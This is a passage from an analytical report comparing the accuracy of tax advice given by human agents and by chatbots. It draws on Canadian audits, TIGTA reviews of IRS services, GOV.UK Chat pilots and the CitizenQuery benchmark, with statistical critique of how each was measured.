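The Canada Revenue Agency described its 94 percent accuracy rate in two ways. The opening statement printed in its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) gives it as the rate for account-specific calls and claims that the Auditor General had confirmed it. The notes for the same hearing give it as the result of all 130,000 reviews that year, including general calls. The auditors' recordings support 94 percent for account-specific calls on individual taxes and benefits, where the auditors found 93 and 98 percent, but not on business taxes, where they found 71 percent.

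The auditors tested the reviewers' leniency by rescoring the calls in a representative sample of 51 quality reviews. The counts below are again inferred from percentages, and they add up to 51.

| Area | Reviews | Agency: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 31 | 27 (87%) | 26 (84%) | 23 (74%) |
| Benefits | 10 | 8 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 6 (60%) |
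| Business taxes | 10 | 10 (100%) | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Total | 51 | 45 (88%) | 43 (84%) | 34 (67%) |

The agency's reviewers and the auditors differed by only two calls on accuracy. The reviewers erred mostly on completeness, passing 45 calls as both accurate and complete when the auditors found only 34 complete. The agency's rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how rarely agents said something false on real calls, but a poor measure of how often callers learned everything they needed. Medicare's reviewers had also passed partial answers in 2004.

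Some reviews were careless. One reviewer marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. When reviewers found a mistake, the agency did not contact the caller to correct it. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on reviews in 2024–25 but only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback and training, which is less than half an hour per agent.

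Agents had little reason to put accuracy first. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9 percent of an agent's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and keeping calls short made up 45 percent. An agent who put a caller on hold to check a rule could lose more marks for the extra time than they gained for the right answer. The agency accepted the auditors' criticism and promised to review its evaluation rules by September 2026. In July 2025, it had already cut reviews from eight to five per agent per month to save money.

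### "The 100,000 sample over 167"

The agency told Parliament that it accepted the findings but argued that they rested on a small sample. Its written statement based the 17 percent on all 167 calls, although the calls covered three services and the figure came from only one of them. The commissioner, Bob Hamilton, spoke of about 167 questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. Both descriptions made the evidence for the 17 percent sound stronger than it was, which weakened the agency's own argument.

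In December, Wayne Long, the Secretary of State responsible for the agency, said he would take "the 100,000 sample over 167 any day", where the larger sample is the agency's own reviews. He also told Canadians that they do get accurate information (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2025).

A sample of 100,000 makes random error negligible, at about 0.15 percentage points for a rate of 94 percent, but it doesn't correct for reviewers who pass incomplete answers. Four-fifths of those calls were also account-specific, so Long was comparing a precise rate for mostly account-specific calls with a rough rate for general questions. If the 20 percent share holds, the agency's reviews included about 20,000 general calls, and a separate accuracy rate for those would have addressed the auditors' finding far better than the overall rate did.

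Long and Hamilton had a fair point about the size of the auditors' test, but they focused on the number of calls when the weakness was the small number of questions. More calls would not have fixed that.

In February 2026 the Canada Revenue Agency reported that its staff had given accurate information 92 percent of the time that fiscal year. Its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) describes this as in line with the Auditor General's findings on "personal account calls". That claim is narrower and easier to defend than Long's, but it leaves out the general questions, where the problems arose.

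### Six questions for the chatbots

The agency launched a chatbot called Charlie on its website in February 2020. Charlie was rule-based, meaning it matched each question to an answer written in advance, and it could not look at anyone's account. The auditors asked it six tax questions, two from each of the three areas, and also put questions to other public web-based AI tools. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, and the other tools answered five. The auditors also noted that Charlie's answers were brief and gave little context.

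The auditors did not name the other tools or say when they ran the test. The calls ended in May 2025 and the audit period in June, so the results describe the tools as they were in about spring 2025. They don't show what a taxpayer would find in December 2026.

On the day she released the report, Hogan said that Charlie, at 33 percent, was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes, according to a story carried by CJME. She told the committee, more broadly, that 33 percent was better than people could expect if they called with general questions.

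The broader claim does not follow from her own figures. Charlie's six questions were split equally among individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and the agents' accuracy rate for that mix is 42 percent, not 17. Her version for CJME names the personal tax rate, but it compares Charlie's score across all three subjects with the agents' rate on their worst one. A fair comparison would have used Charlie's score on the two individual tax questions alone, which could only have been 0, 50 or 100 percent.

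Six questions are too few to say much about Charlie's accuracy. An exact 95 percent range covers every true accuracy rate that could plausibly have produced the score. For 2 out of 6, its lower end is the rate at which a tool would get two or more right only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would get two or fewer right only 2.5 percent of the time.

| | Right | Rate | Exact 95 percent range |
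|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 of 6 | 33% | 4% to 78% |
| Other public AI tools | 5 of 6 | 83% | 36% to 100% |

The ranges overlap widely. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 answers belong to Charlie, and 224 of them split the seven accurate answers at least as unevenly as two and five. The probability is therefore 224/924, or 0.24. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

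Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both sides presumably faced the same six questions. A paired comparison looks only at the questions on which they differed. In the best case for the other tools, they got right everything that Charlie did and three more. If the two sides were equally accurate, all three differences would favour the same side one time in four, like three coin tosses landing the same way, so the p-value is 0.25 and the conclusion does not change. If the same rates had held over 12 questions, with four right for Charlie and ten for the others, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about 0.04. Six more questions, which might have taken an afternoon, could have made the difference statistically significant.

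If the agents had answered the chatbots' six questions, two from each area, as accurately as they answered the test calls, they would have got two or fewer right about half the time and five or six right about 4 percent of the time. Charlie therefore looks about as accurate as the agents, and the other tools look more accurate. This comparison holds only if the six questions were as hard as those in the calls and the auditors scored them in the same way.

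### How the chatbot test differed from the calls

| | Test calls | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | At most five, perhaps per call | Six, perhaps different ones |
| Attempts | 167 calls, to many agents | Apparently one attempt per question |
| Channel | Telephone, after a wait of about 33 minutes on the ordinary lines | Typed on a web page |
| Facts about the caller | Unknown whether agents had to ask | Unknown whether the tester typed them in |
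| Scores | Accuracy and completeness | Accuracy only |
| Who gave the answers | Agents for one agency | One chatbot, and several other tools under one score |

The auditors did not say whether the six questions were ones they had also asked in their calls. If they asked only five questions across all their calls, at least one of the six was new. Hogan told the committee that the six were "general in nature", so they may have been simpler than the ones agents got wrong.

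Probing, or asking for missing facts, could matter as much as the questions. IRS agents had failed most often at this step, and the chatbots skipped it if the tester typed every relevant fact into the first message. The auditors did not say whether the tester did so.

The lack of a completeness score probably made Charlie look better. The auditors thought its answers gave "minimal additional information", and agents' scores on benefits and business taxes fell by more than 20 points once completeness was counted. The other tools tend to give longer answers, so their scores might have fallen less than Charlie's.

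Pooling several tools into one score causes a different problem. "5 out of 6" might mean that every tool scored five, that the average was about five, or that at least one tool got each of five questions right. Suppose that three tools each answered half of all questions accurately, and that their mistakes were independent. The chance that at least one of them was right on a given question would be:

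1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

Over six questions, that comes to about five correct answers. A user who consults one tool would be right half the time, while the pooled score would be 83 percent. The auditors may well have counted more strictly than this, but their published sentence fits all three readings.

Anthony Housefather, a government member, asked Hogan how Charlie, the agency's specialised tool, could be worse than one that anybody can use. She explained that the agency had loaded it only with general information on personal income tax, so it had trouble with business questions. If it missed both business questions, it got two of the other four right. The limitation doesn't excuse Charlie's performance for business owners who use the agency's website, but it means that the score reflects what the agency had put into Charlie as well as how well rule-based chatbots work.

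### The generative chatbot

When the auditors made their calls, the agency was already running a second, generative chatbot, which writes a new answer to each question using the agency's web pages. The agency told Parliament that this beta version answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. The result of two out of six applies only to the rule-based chatbot, Charlie.

As part of its response to the audit, the agency planned to expand the generative chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November 2025, and to cover businesses and trusts as well as individuals. This would address the gap that Hogan had described, but it might not make the answers more accurate, since a larger collection also gives the software more chances to pick the wrong page.

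Several academics thought the agency should improve its agents' answers before pursuing AI. In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy and digital technology, argued that chatbots depend on accurate data from human agents, so the agency should first find out why its agents get answers wrong. The argument is strong if the cause is bad guidance, because a chatbot that uses the same guidance will repeat the mistake. It is weaker if agents are rushed, poorly trained or unable to find the right page, since a chatbot does not have those problems. The public tools answered five of six questions correctly, which is some evidence that correct answers were available to anyone who could find them.

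Adegboyega Ojo of Carleton University preferred to have machines answer common questions and specialists take the complex ones. He wanted people to oversee the system because even sophisticated chatbots can miss the context. Jasmin Manseau of the University of Ottawa thought the public would use a chatbot it trusted, and spoke of reaching accuracy of 70, 80 or 90 percent. None of the three could say whether the generative chatbot met such a standard, because the agency had published no accuracy rate for it.

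Documents that the agency tabled in Parliament in December put the generative version of Charlie at about 90 percent accuracy in tests before release, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). Nardi also reports that Charlie once had an "accuracy threshold" of 70 percent and takes this to mean that 30 percent of its answers in testing were wrong, but the term could equally mean the lowest score the agency would accept. The 90 percent figure is hard to use without knowing how many questions were asked, where they came from and how referrals were counted.

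The agency gave no accuracy figure for the live service, saying that nobody could determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. That is true of the exact number, but an estimate needs only a sample. If experts scored 400 randomly chosen transcripts and found 90 percent accurate, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The agency is already familiar with this approach, since it reviews over 100,000 recorded calls a year.

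The result from such a sample would again depend on the mix of questions. People asked Charlie over 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services between February and April 2025, and in 2024 the agency classed nearly 180,000 interactions as "chit chat". An accuracy rate that included these would be a poor measure of Charlie's tax advice. To compare Charlie with the agents, whose rates were 17, 56 and 54 percent, the agency would have to score the tax questions separately and divide them by area.

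The generative chatbot was still in beta in February 2026, when the agency published its 92 percent accuracy rate for staff but no rate for the chatbot. The agency does not appear to have published a rate for the chatbot by December 2026 either.

A different federal service, AI Answers, did publish results. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, with separate instructions for ten institutions, including the tax agency. Canada.ca (2025) reports its accuracy as 94 percent in a trial in June and July 2025, 95 percent in October and November, and 96.7 percent in a trial that ran into January 2026. The three trials covered 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30 percent of them, or about 2,350. That sample is far larger than the audit's six-question chatbot test, and the random error on the combined rate would be about one percentage point.

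These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate the advice was on tax. The trials covered dozens of institutions, and the published totals do not separate tax questions from questions about passports or health. Users chose what to ask, as real callers do, so the closest human comparison would be the recorded general calls rather than the auditors' test calls. Agents were accurate in about 20 of the 27 recorded general calls, or 74 percent. Even that comparison is loose, because the experts who scored AI Answers and the auditors who scored the calls used different rules.

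The agency also wants to give its agents AI tools. Melanie Serjak, an assistant commissioner, told the committee in late October 2025 that the agency was looking at tools to help them give complete and accurate answers, according to CJME. The federal Taxpayers' Ombudsperson supported the idea in The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026), as long as people still make the decisions on taxpayers' accounts. If the Canadian agency made the same test calls to agents with and without the new tools, it could get a clearer result than the IRS did with its Boston software.

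## US tax offices, telephones and chat, 2025 and 2026

TIGTA examined staff and software separately, whereas the Canadian auditors covered both in one audit. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it published four reports: two on IRS telephone lines, one on walk-in offices and one on chat. Its auditors posed as taxpayers at the offices, listened to recordings of real telephone calls, and checked the chatbot's replies one by one.

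### Ninety-one visits to tax offices

The IRS had about 360 walk-in offices, called Taxpayer Assistance Centers, in 2025. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits to 82 of these offices between February and May 2025. TIGTA chose offices that its auditors could easily reach, so the results cannot be generalized to the other offices. Each visitor asked one of three general questions.

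| Subject | What the visitor asked | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Injured spouse | My spouse's refund last year went towards old unpaid taxes. Now that we are filing jointly, can I get my share of any refund? | 20 |
| Selling a home | I bought a home last year and had to sell it to move for work. Do I owe tax on the sale? | 4 |
| College costs | Can I get a credit for my dependant's college tuition? | 4 |

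TIGTA checked answers against the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, a program that IRS staff must use for questions like these. The program prompts the employee to ask the taxpayer a series of questions, then gives an answer that fits the taxpayer's situation. TIGTA did not publish the answers it expected, but one of them is in the IRS instructions for Form 8379. Someone whose share of a joint refund went towards a spouse's overdue debts can file that form to get the share back. The other two answers depend on facts that the visitor had not mentioned, such as how long she lived in the home or how far the student had got in college, so the employee had to ask about them.

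Security guards refused entry on nine visits, and two offices had closed unexpectedly. On another 19 visits, an employee, such as a greeter at the front desk, gave a brief reply that was incomplete or inaccurate. On 17 of those visits, the employee told the visitor to make an appointment, although the booking system showed a slot free immediately or within the hour.

That left 61 visits on which TIGTA considered that its staff had received help, and employees answered 28 of them wrongly, or 46 percent. The 33 correct answers give three possible accuracy rates:

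- 33 of the 61 visits with help: 54 percent
- 33 of the 80 visits on which someone gave an answer, counting the 19 brief replies: 41 percent
- 33 of all 91 visits: 36 percent

The injured-spouse question accounts for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. It may be much harder than the others, or it may only have come up more often. TIGTA did not publish the number of visits for each question, so the table shows what three possible splits of the 61 visits would mean.

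| Visits with the injured-spouse question | Wrong on that question | Wrong on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 30 | 67% | 26% |
| 44 | 45% | 47% |

If the visitors asked each question equally often, almost every employee who heard the injured-spouse question got it wrong, and the 46 percent mostly reflects one gap in knowledge, which would call for an hour's training on one form. If they asked it on 44 visits, it was no harder than the other questions, and staff did badly on all of them. Fixing that would take much more than an hour's training.

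### The program that staff left unused

TIGTA ran a smaller version of the same test a year earlier. Its report *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve Services* (2025) covers 28 visits in the spring of 2024, also with three questions. Visitors got help on 19 visits and a correct answer on 11, or 58 percent of the visits with help and 39 percent of all visits. These rates are close to the 2025 figures, although the questions were different.

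The 2024 report also records when employees used the program. They did not use it on ten visits, and answered three of those correctly. If they used it on the other nine, as the report implies, they answered eight of those correctly. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

This comparison overstates how much the program helped. On four of the ten visits without it, the employee just told the visitor to look at the IRS website, and TIGTA scored the answer as incomplete. Employees who send someone to a website have, almost by definition, not used the program. Without those four visits, the comparison is eight out of nine with the program against three out of six without it, a difference that could easily be luck. The employees who used the program may also have been better trained.

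One of the 2024 questions was doubtful. The visitor said that her spouse had owed income tax before they married, and asked whether she qualified for "innocent spouse relief". TIGTA defines that relief as covering extra tax caused by errors on a joint return, so it would not cover a debt from before the marriage. Injured-spouse relief, which returns money taken from a refund to pay a spouse's debts, fits her situation better. Two employees gave guidance on injured-spouse relief, and TIGTA marked both wrong. They may have ignored what she asked or worked out what she needed. Counting both as right would raise the 2024 rate from 58 to 68 percent. The 2025 question described the situation without naming the relief, which is fairer to the employee and closer to how a real taxpayer would ask.

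In January 2025 the IRS warned staff in a memorandum that they could be disciplined for not using the program. TIGTA's 2025 visits began a few weeks later, and its visitors still found employees answering questions without the program. Managers explained that some employees could not switch from account questions to tax law, and that others had tried to answer questions beyond their training.

The IRS agreed to all four of TIGTA's recommendations. In December 2025 it added a reminder about the program to its appointment software, and it promised to provide annual refresher training and repeat the warning about discipline. *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes a part of the IRS's written reply that concerns appointment slots, not wrong answers. A reminder on the screen may work better than another memorandum because it appears while the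 taxpayer is still at the desk.

### Courteous calls and accurate calls

TIGTA's *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (October 2025) covers how the IRS handled calls, but not whether its answers were accurate. After nearly 250 complaints from taxpayers, TIGTA's evaluators listened to 831 recordings of calls that the IRS received on five lines in April and May 2024. They counted 51 callers whom the agent treated discourteously, 24 who spent too long on hold and 15 who were disturbed by background noise. Another 128 calls, or 15 percent, dropped or disconnected, and the evaluators could not tell who or what had ended them.

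The overall figures are a rough measure even of courtesy, because TIGTA combined the five lines without weighting them. The main line for individual accounts took 68 percent of the calls but supplied only 39 percent of the recordings, while the Spanish-language line for people with a balance due took 6 percent of the calls and supplied 27 percent of the recordings.

The June 2026 report did score accuracy. Its auditors found that agents gave inaccurate information in 14 (7 percent) of the 200 recorded calls, which were from February to May 2025. Altogether, 52 of the 200 callers got poor service, most often because the call dropped, the agent failed to transfer it, or the hold was too long.

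The TIGTA auditors compared each call with IRS procedures rather than with a prepared set of correct answers, and they sought IRS managers' agreement on the calls they had marked down. They also counted a transfer to the wrong department as inaccurate information, though this is closer to a bad referral than to a false statement about tax.

The 14 calls are 7 percent of the sample, but the share among all callers could be quite different. TIGTA took 50 recordings from a line with 76,000 calls and only 34 from one with 1.7 million, so each mistake sampled from the busier line represents about 33 times as many callers. TIGTA did not publish how many of the 14 came from each line, but the number of poor calls on each line limits the possibilities. Within those limits, the true share of callers who got inaccurate information could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent, before allowing for sampling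 error.

These five lines handle balances due, income the IRS believes a taxpayer left out, individual accounts, identity theft, and cases with the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that helps taxpayers with unresolved problems. Nearly all of that work is specific to a taxpayer's account, so the 93 percent, like the high rates in the Canadian recordings, is a poor guide to how well agents would handle a question about selling a home.

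Many other callers never reached an agent. Hussein (2026) reports in *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* that in the 2026 tax season the IRS answered 59 percent of calls on its main account lines, 34 percent on its compliance lines and 19 percent on its line for victims of identity theft.

### Checking a chatbot's replies one by one

The chatbot that TIGTA examined serves people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The IRS launched it in December 2021 on four of its web pages, including the one for making payments. Users click through menus or, in the English version, type into a search box. The software is rule-based, like Canada's Charlie, and returns fixed replies. Users who need more help can move to live chat, where a human agent types the replies. The agent can answer general questions for anyone but must verify the user's identity before discussing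 an account.

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports a content review of the chatbot in March 2025, which examined the replies the system can give without sampling people's conversations with it. The auditors followed 206 routes through the menus, from the opening prompt to the closing survey, and found 29 replies that needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box, and for 44 of them the chatbot did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient reply. For "Debit Card" it displayed the opening menu again, and for some other terms it displayed computer code.

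A content review suits this kind of software because the same click always brings up the same reply, so checking each route once is enough. A generative chatbot can word its answer differently every time. The review also identifies specific faults that can be repaired, and the IRS reported that it had since corrected the broken links and insufficient replies. If the auditors repeated the same checks today, the chatbot might pass nearly all of them, but that would not show how it handles terms they never tried.

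A content review cannot show how often users get bad answers, because it counts each of the 206 routes equally, whether ten people use it or ten thousand. The 29 faulty replies would be 14 percent of the total if only 2 percent of users saw them, and also if one of them was on the route for making a payment and half of all users saw it. The review does not test whether a worried taxpayer, who may not know the official name for the problem, would pick the right route.

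The auditors were also checking whether replies were sufficient rather than whether they were true, and none of the faults TIGTA describes is a false statement about tax. In the search-box test, 83 percent of the 53 terms failed. That is alarming as a measure of usability, but it does not mean that the chatbot misinformed 83 percent of the people who typed something. TIGTA does not explain how its auditors chose the terms, and testing the words users type most often might have given a better or worse result.

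Press articles drew opposite conclusions from the report. FedScoop's *IRS live chat apps have room for improvement, watchdog finds* reported that the IRS was providing a good service through chat. It attributed to TIGTA the view that live chat was "effective and efficient", but TIGTA had used that phrase to describe what it set out to determine, and found that the IRS had never assessed whether chat worked. The article also gave the 29 and the 44 without their totals, so readers could not see that the first was 14 percent and the second 83 percent. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, warned that the chatbot's incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. TIGTA had said this could happen if chat gave inaccurate information, but had not measured how often it did.

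### A record of 603 chats at once

The IRS's own chat statistics were too unreliable to fill these gaps. The system lets an agent open no more than three chats at once, but 193 records showed between 4 and 603. The highest figure was one agent's average over a single hour.

IRS technicians thought that agents might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the measured handling time. This can hardly explain the 603 simultaneous chats, because the system closes an abandoned window after four hours, and no agent could open hundreds of chats in that time. In April 2025 the IRS limited agents to one chat at a time, but reports for that autumn showed up to 11 at once. By December 2025 neither the IRS nor the software vendor had found the cause.

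The figures on chat outcomes were also unreliable. Agents must close each chat with one code, but the reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Some agents had entered several codes and others none. TIGTA classed 46 percent of the total as resolved. The total includes people who left before an agent replied, whom the IRS does not count. Without them, the rate is 58 percent.

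Neither figure would measure accuracy even if the codes were reliable. An agent who gives a wrong answer to a satisfied taxpayer closes the chat as resolved. The codes also treat referrals inconsistently, since sending a taxpayer to another part of the IRS counts as resolved but sending them to the debt-collection telephone line counts as unresolved. A survey might have caught some errors, but the chatbot's survey covers only whether the information was helpful, and IRS officials admitted that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies.

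The auditors read transcripts of chats with human agents only to see whether agents handled several chats at once, and did not check whether the advice was correct. They picked 40 of the 253 agents whose statistics suggested this and confirmed it for 24. The 60 percent is a share of agents already under suspicion, not of all agents or of chats. The report does not give the number of chats the auditors read.

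### Comparing staff with software

| | Offices | Recorded calls, 2026 report | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Auditors posing as taxpayers | Real taxpayers | Auditors clicking and typing |
| Subject | Three questions on tax law | Mostly the caller's own account | Tax debts and unfiled returns |
| Standard | The program that staff must use | IRS procedures | Whether the reply was sufficient |
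| What TIGTA counted | Visits | Calls | Menu routes and search terms |
| Result | 54% correct, where staff helped | 93% without inaccurate information | 86% of routes and 17% of terms passed |

The figures in the bottom row are not comparable across columns, because no question appears in more than one column and no two columns use the same standard. They therefore do not show that software does better than office staff (86 against 54), worse than telephone agents (86 against 93), or far worse than both (17 against 54 and 93). They also do not show that telephone agents give better advice than office staff, since the callers mostly asked about their own files.

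The comparison matters more now than when TIGTA did its fieldwork. IRS officials told TIGTA that their AI strategy was on hold indefinitely while the Treasury wrote its own. By October 2026, the head of the agency wanted AI to make up for a workforce that had shrunk by more than a quarter the year before, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026).

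Small changes to each audit would have allowed the comparison. The office report needed to add only three numbers, one for each question, giving the number of visits with help. Readers could then have compared the human accuracy rate on each question with that of any software that answered it.

Scoring the 831 recordings from the courtesy test for accuracy would have given taxpayers useful information about the telephone service, but not enough, because those lines also deal mainly with accounts. Auditors would have had to call the IRS and ask the same three questions. Sixty test calls would have been roughly as many as the office visits on which auditors got help.

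For chat, the auditors could have typed the same questions into the chatbot, then moved on to live chat without logging in and asked an agent. That would test software and staff on the same screen, with the same wording and answer key. Only the injured-spouse question would be a fair test of this chatbot, which deals with tax debts. For the home sale and the college credit, the natural choice is the Interactive Tax Assistant on the IRS website, which, according to the IRS, asks the user a series of questions and then gives an answer. The IRS describes it alongside the program that staff use in offices and on the telephone.

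That pairing makes the staff program a poor source for the answer key. If the program defines the right answers, the public version will almost always be marked correct when the user answers its questions correctly, and the test would miss any mistakes in the program. Tax specialists would have to write the key from the law. Testers would also have to use the public version as an ordinary taxpayer would, starting with a problem and not knowing which topic to choose.

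In an earlier audit, TIGTA staff used the same method to test several channels, posing as taxpayers on the telephone, on the IRS website and in walk-in offices. According to the TIGTA announcement, they received accurate answers to every tax-law question, so the results cannot be used to rank the channels. A new test would need some questions that staff often get wrong, such as the injured-spouse question, which had 20 wrong answers in 2025.

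## How AI chatbots for public services have been tested

Testers have to ask a generative chatbot questions and grade a sample of its answers, as auditors do with call-centre agents. TIGTA's method of checking every reply once does not work because the chatbot has no fixed set of replies. It writes them using a language model, a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text.

### GOV.UK Chat and its users' own questions

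The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs gov.uk, the UK government's guidance website. Its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, searches that guidance for passages that match a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes an early trial in which GDS invited 1,000 people to use a prototype and had experts grade a sample of the answers for accuracy and completeness. GDS published no rates, but concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for gov.uk. The few invented facts mostly came in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

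Two public pilots followed. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a phone app over four weeks. Users chose their own questions, on subjects from tax to visas. This makes the mix of questions more realistic than in any test-call audit, although people who volunteer to try a chatbot may ask different things from people who ring a helpline.

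Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. The accuracy rate rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest. The service reviewed 1,338 answers from the app pilot, and if the 90 percent comes from those, its margin of error is about 1.6 points. Clustering by question should matter much less than in a test-call audit, because users rarely repeat one another's questions word for word.

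The base of the 90 percent needs more care. GOV.UK Chat answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the service had divided accurate answers by all such questions, the accuracy rate could not exceed 88 percent. The 90 percent must therefore leave out questions that got no answer, unless the two figures come from different sets of questions. Combining them gives the chance that a question within scope gets an accurate answer:

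0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79, or 79 percent

The scoring of partial answers, by contrast, lowers the accuracy rate. Graders pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed correctly answered part of the question. Some partial answers are deliberate. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when gov.uk does not hold a complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and directs the user to the closest guidance. More than 90 percent of the answers are therefore probably free of false statements. The service treats accuracy and completeness as separate criteria, so it could publish a rate for each, as the Canadian auditors did.

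A grader who reads a transcript also knows only what the user typed. The chatbot can now ask for clarification when the wording is ambiguous, but a clearly worded question can still leave out a fact that changes the answer. If Ms. Kennedy asked about her 27-year-old son without mentioning his disability, a grader would mark an answer correct if it applied the ordinary age limit.

User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73 percent found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These figures are consistent with 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses from the app pilot, so each has a margin of error of about 14 points. The early prototype had received similar ratings, with nearly 70 percent finding it useful and just under 65 percent satisfied, although the service itself thought the prototype's answers were too inaccurate.

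Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat launched in the government's app on 14 May 2026. The service says its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on questions about government. The chatbot's 90 percent score is good evidence that its answers usually match the published guidance. But no helpline staff answered the same questions, so the score does not show whether someone who rang the tax or benefits line would have got a better answer. The service also graded its own product, and at the Canadian tax agency, internal reviewers passed many answers that outside auditors found incomplete.

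### A benchmark written and graded by language models

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested general-purpose models instead of a government chatbot. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a language model write questions and answers from them, which left 22,066 pairs after cleaning. They modelled the wording on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit, and gave each question an invented asker with an age, region, income and level of education.

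Of the eleven models tested, seven answered 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. Each model received a question and the asker's details in a single message and had to answer from memory, without searching gov.uk. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot would be if it looked up the guidance before answering.

With so many answers to grade, the researchers used software for nearly all the marking:

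1. A language model wrote the question and the answer key from a gov.uk page. Software split the key into separate facts.
2. The model under test answered the question.
3. A small program looked for refusals and removed them from the scoring.
4. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the answer into single claims.
5. The same grader received the claims and the facts in the key, with instructions to mark a claim as supported only if the key backed it up.
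6. A formula turned the number of supported claims into a score between 0 and 1.
7. People checked a sample of the software's work against their own judgment.

The formula has three parts:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the key, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key for the invented heating grant contains four facts: the household's eligibility, the value of the grant ($600), the deadline for claims (31 March), and the name of the form.

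| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all four facts | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the deadline | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Says the household does not qualify, but gets the rest right | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gives the deadline in four different ways and nothing else | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test-call auditor would fail all of these answers except the first. The formula gives 0.75 to an answer that would cost the household $600 because it treats whether they qualify as one fact among four. The researchers chose the formula partly to stop a model from raising its score by repeating one correct fact, but the printed version does not prevent this because it counts supported claims without checking for repeats.

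The average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These scores are not the share of answers that were right. Refusals hardly affected the results, because no model refused more than 1.4 percent of the questions.

### Signs of trouble in the grading

Claude 4.5 Haiku's score is suspiciously high for such long answers, which contained on average nearly 17 more claims than the key had facts. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an average score of 0.87 requires a precision of at least:

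0.87 / (2 − 0.87) = 0.77

The keys average about 500 characters, enough for perhaps 15 facts. A typical answer would then contain about 32 claims, and the grader would have found support in the key for about 24 of them. Some answers repeated themselves, but people who checked the lists of claims found few overlaps. More likely, the grader accepted claims that the key did not contain, perhaps because they sounded right. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model. It also graded its own answers and placed itself third of the eleven, ahead of every ChatGPT model, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured itself.

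The spread of scores raises another doubt. Suppose that a share z of a model's answers scored zero and the rest all scored about the same. If m is the average score and s the standard deviation, then:

z = s² / (s² + m²)

ChatGPT 5.2 had a mean score of 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives an estimated 14 percent of answers scoring zero. The estimate is also 14 percent for the other three ChatGPT models, although one of them, GPT-4o, is much older. Models of such different ability should not fail equally often. All four answered the same 500 questions, so some of the zeros may come from errors in the answer keys or the grading.

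At least one answer key is clearly flawed. In an example in the paper, an invented employer who is under 18 can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund and asks how to get help from the tax authority. According to the key, the money usually arrives within three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer supplies bank details, even though 10 days is shorter than three weeks. Three people had reviewed 100 question-and-answer pairs from the dataset twice, and the researchers changed their instructions to the question-writing model as a result, but they did not publish how many of the 100 were wrong.

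The check on the grader was also limited. Based on a sample of 100 outputs, the researchers reported that the software mistook about one valid answer in 150 for a refusal and split text into two or three more claims than people did. They described its verdicts on claims as strongly aligned with human judgment but gave no agreement rate. The posts on GOV.UK Chat, which also used a language model as a grader, include none either. By contrast, GAO published enough detail on the joint tax test of 1989 for readers to calculate how often the two graders agreed.

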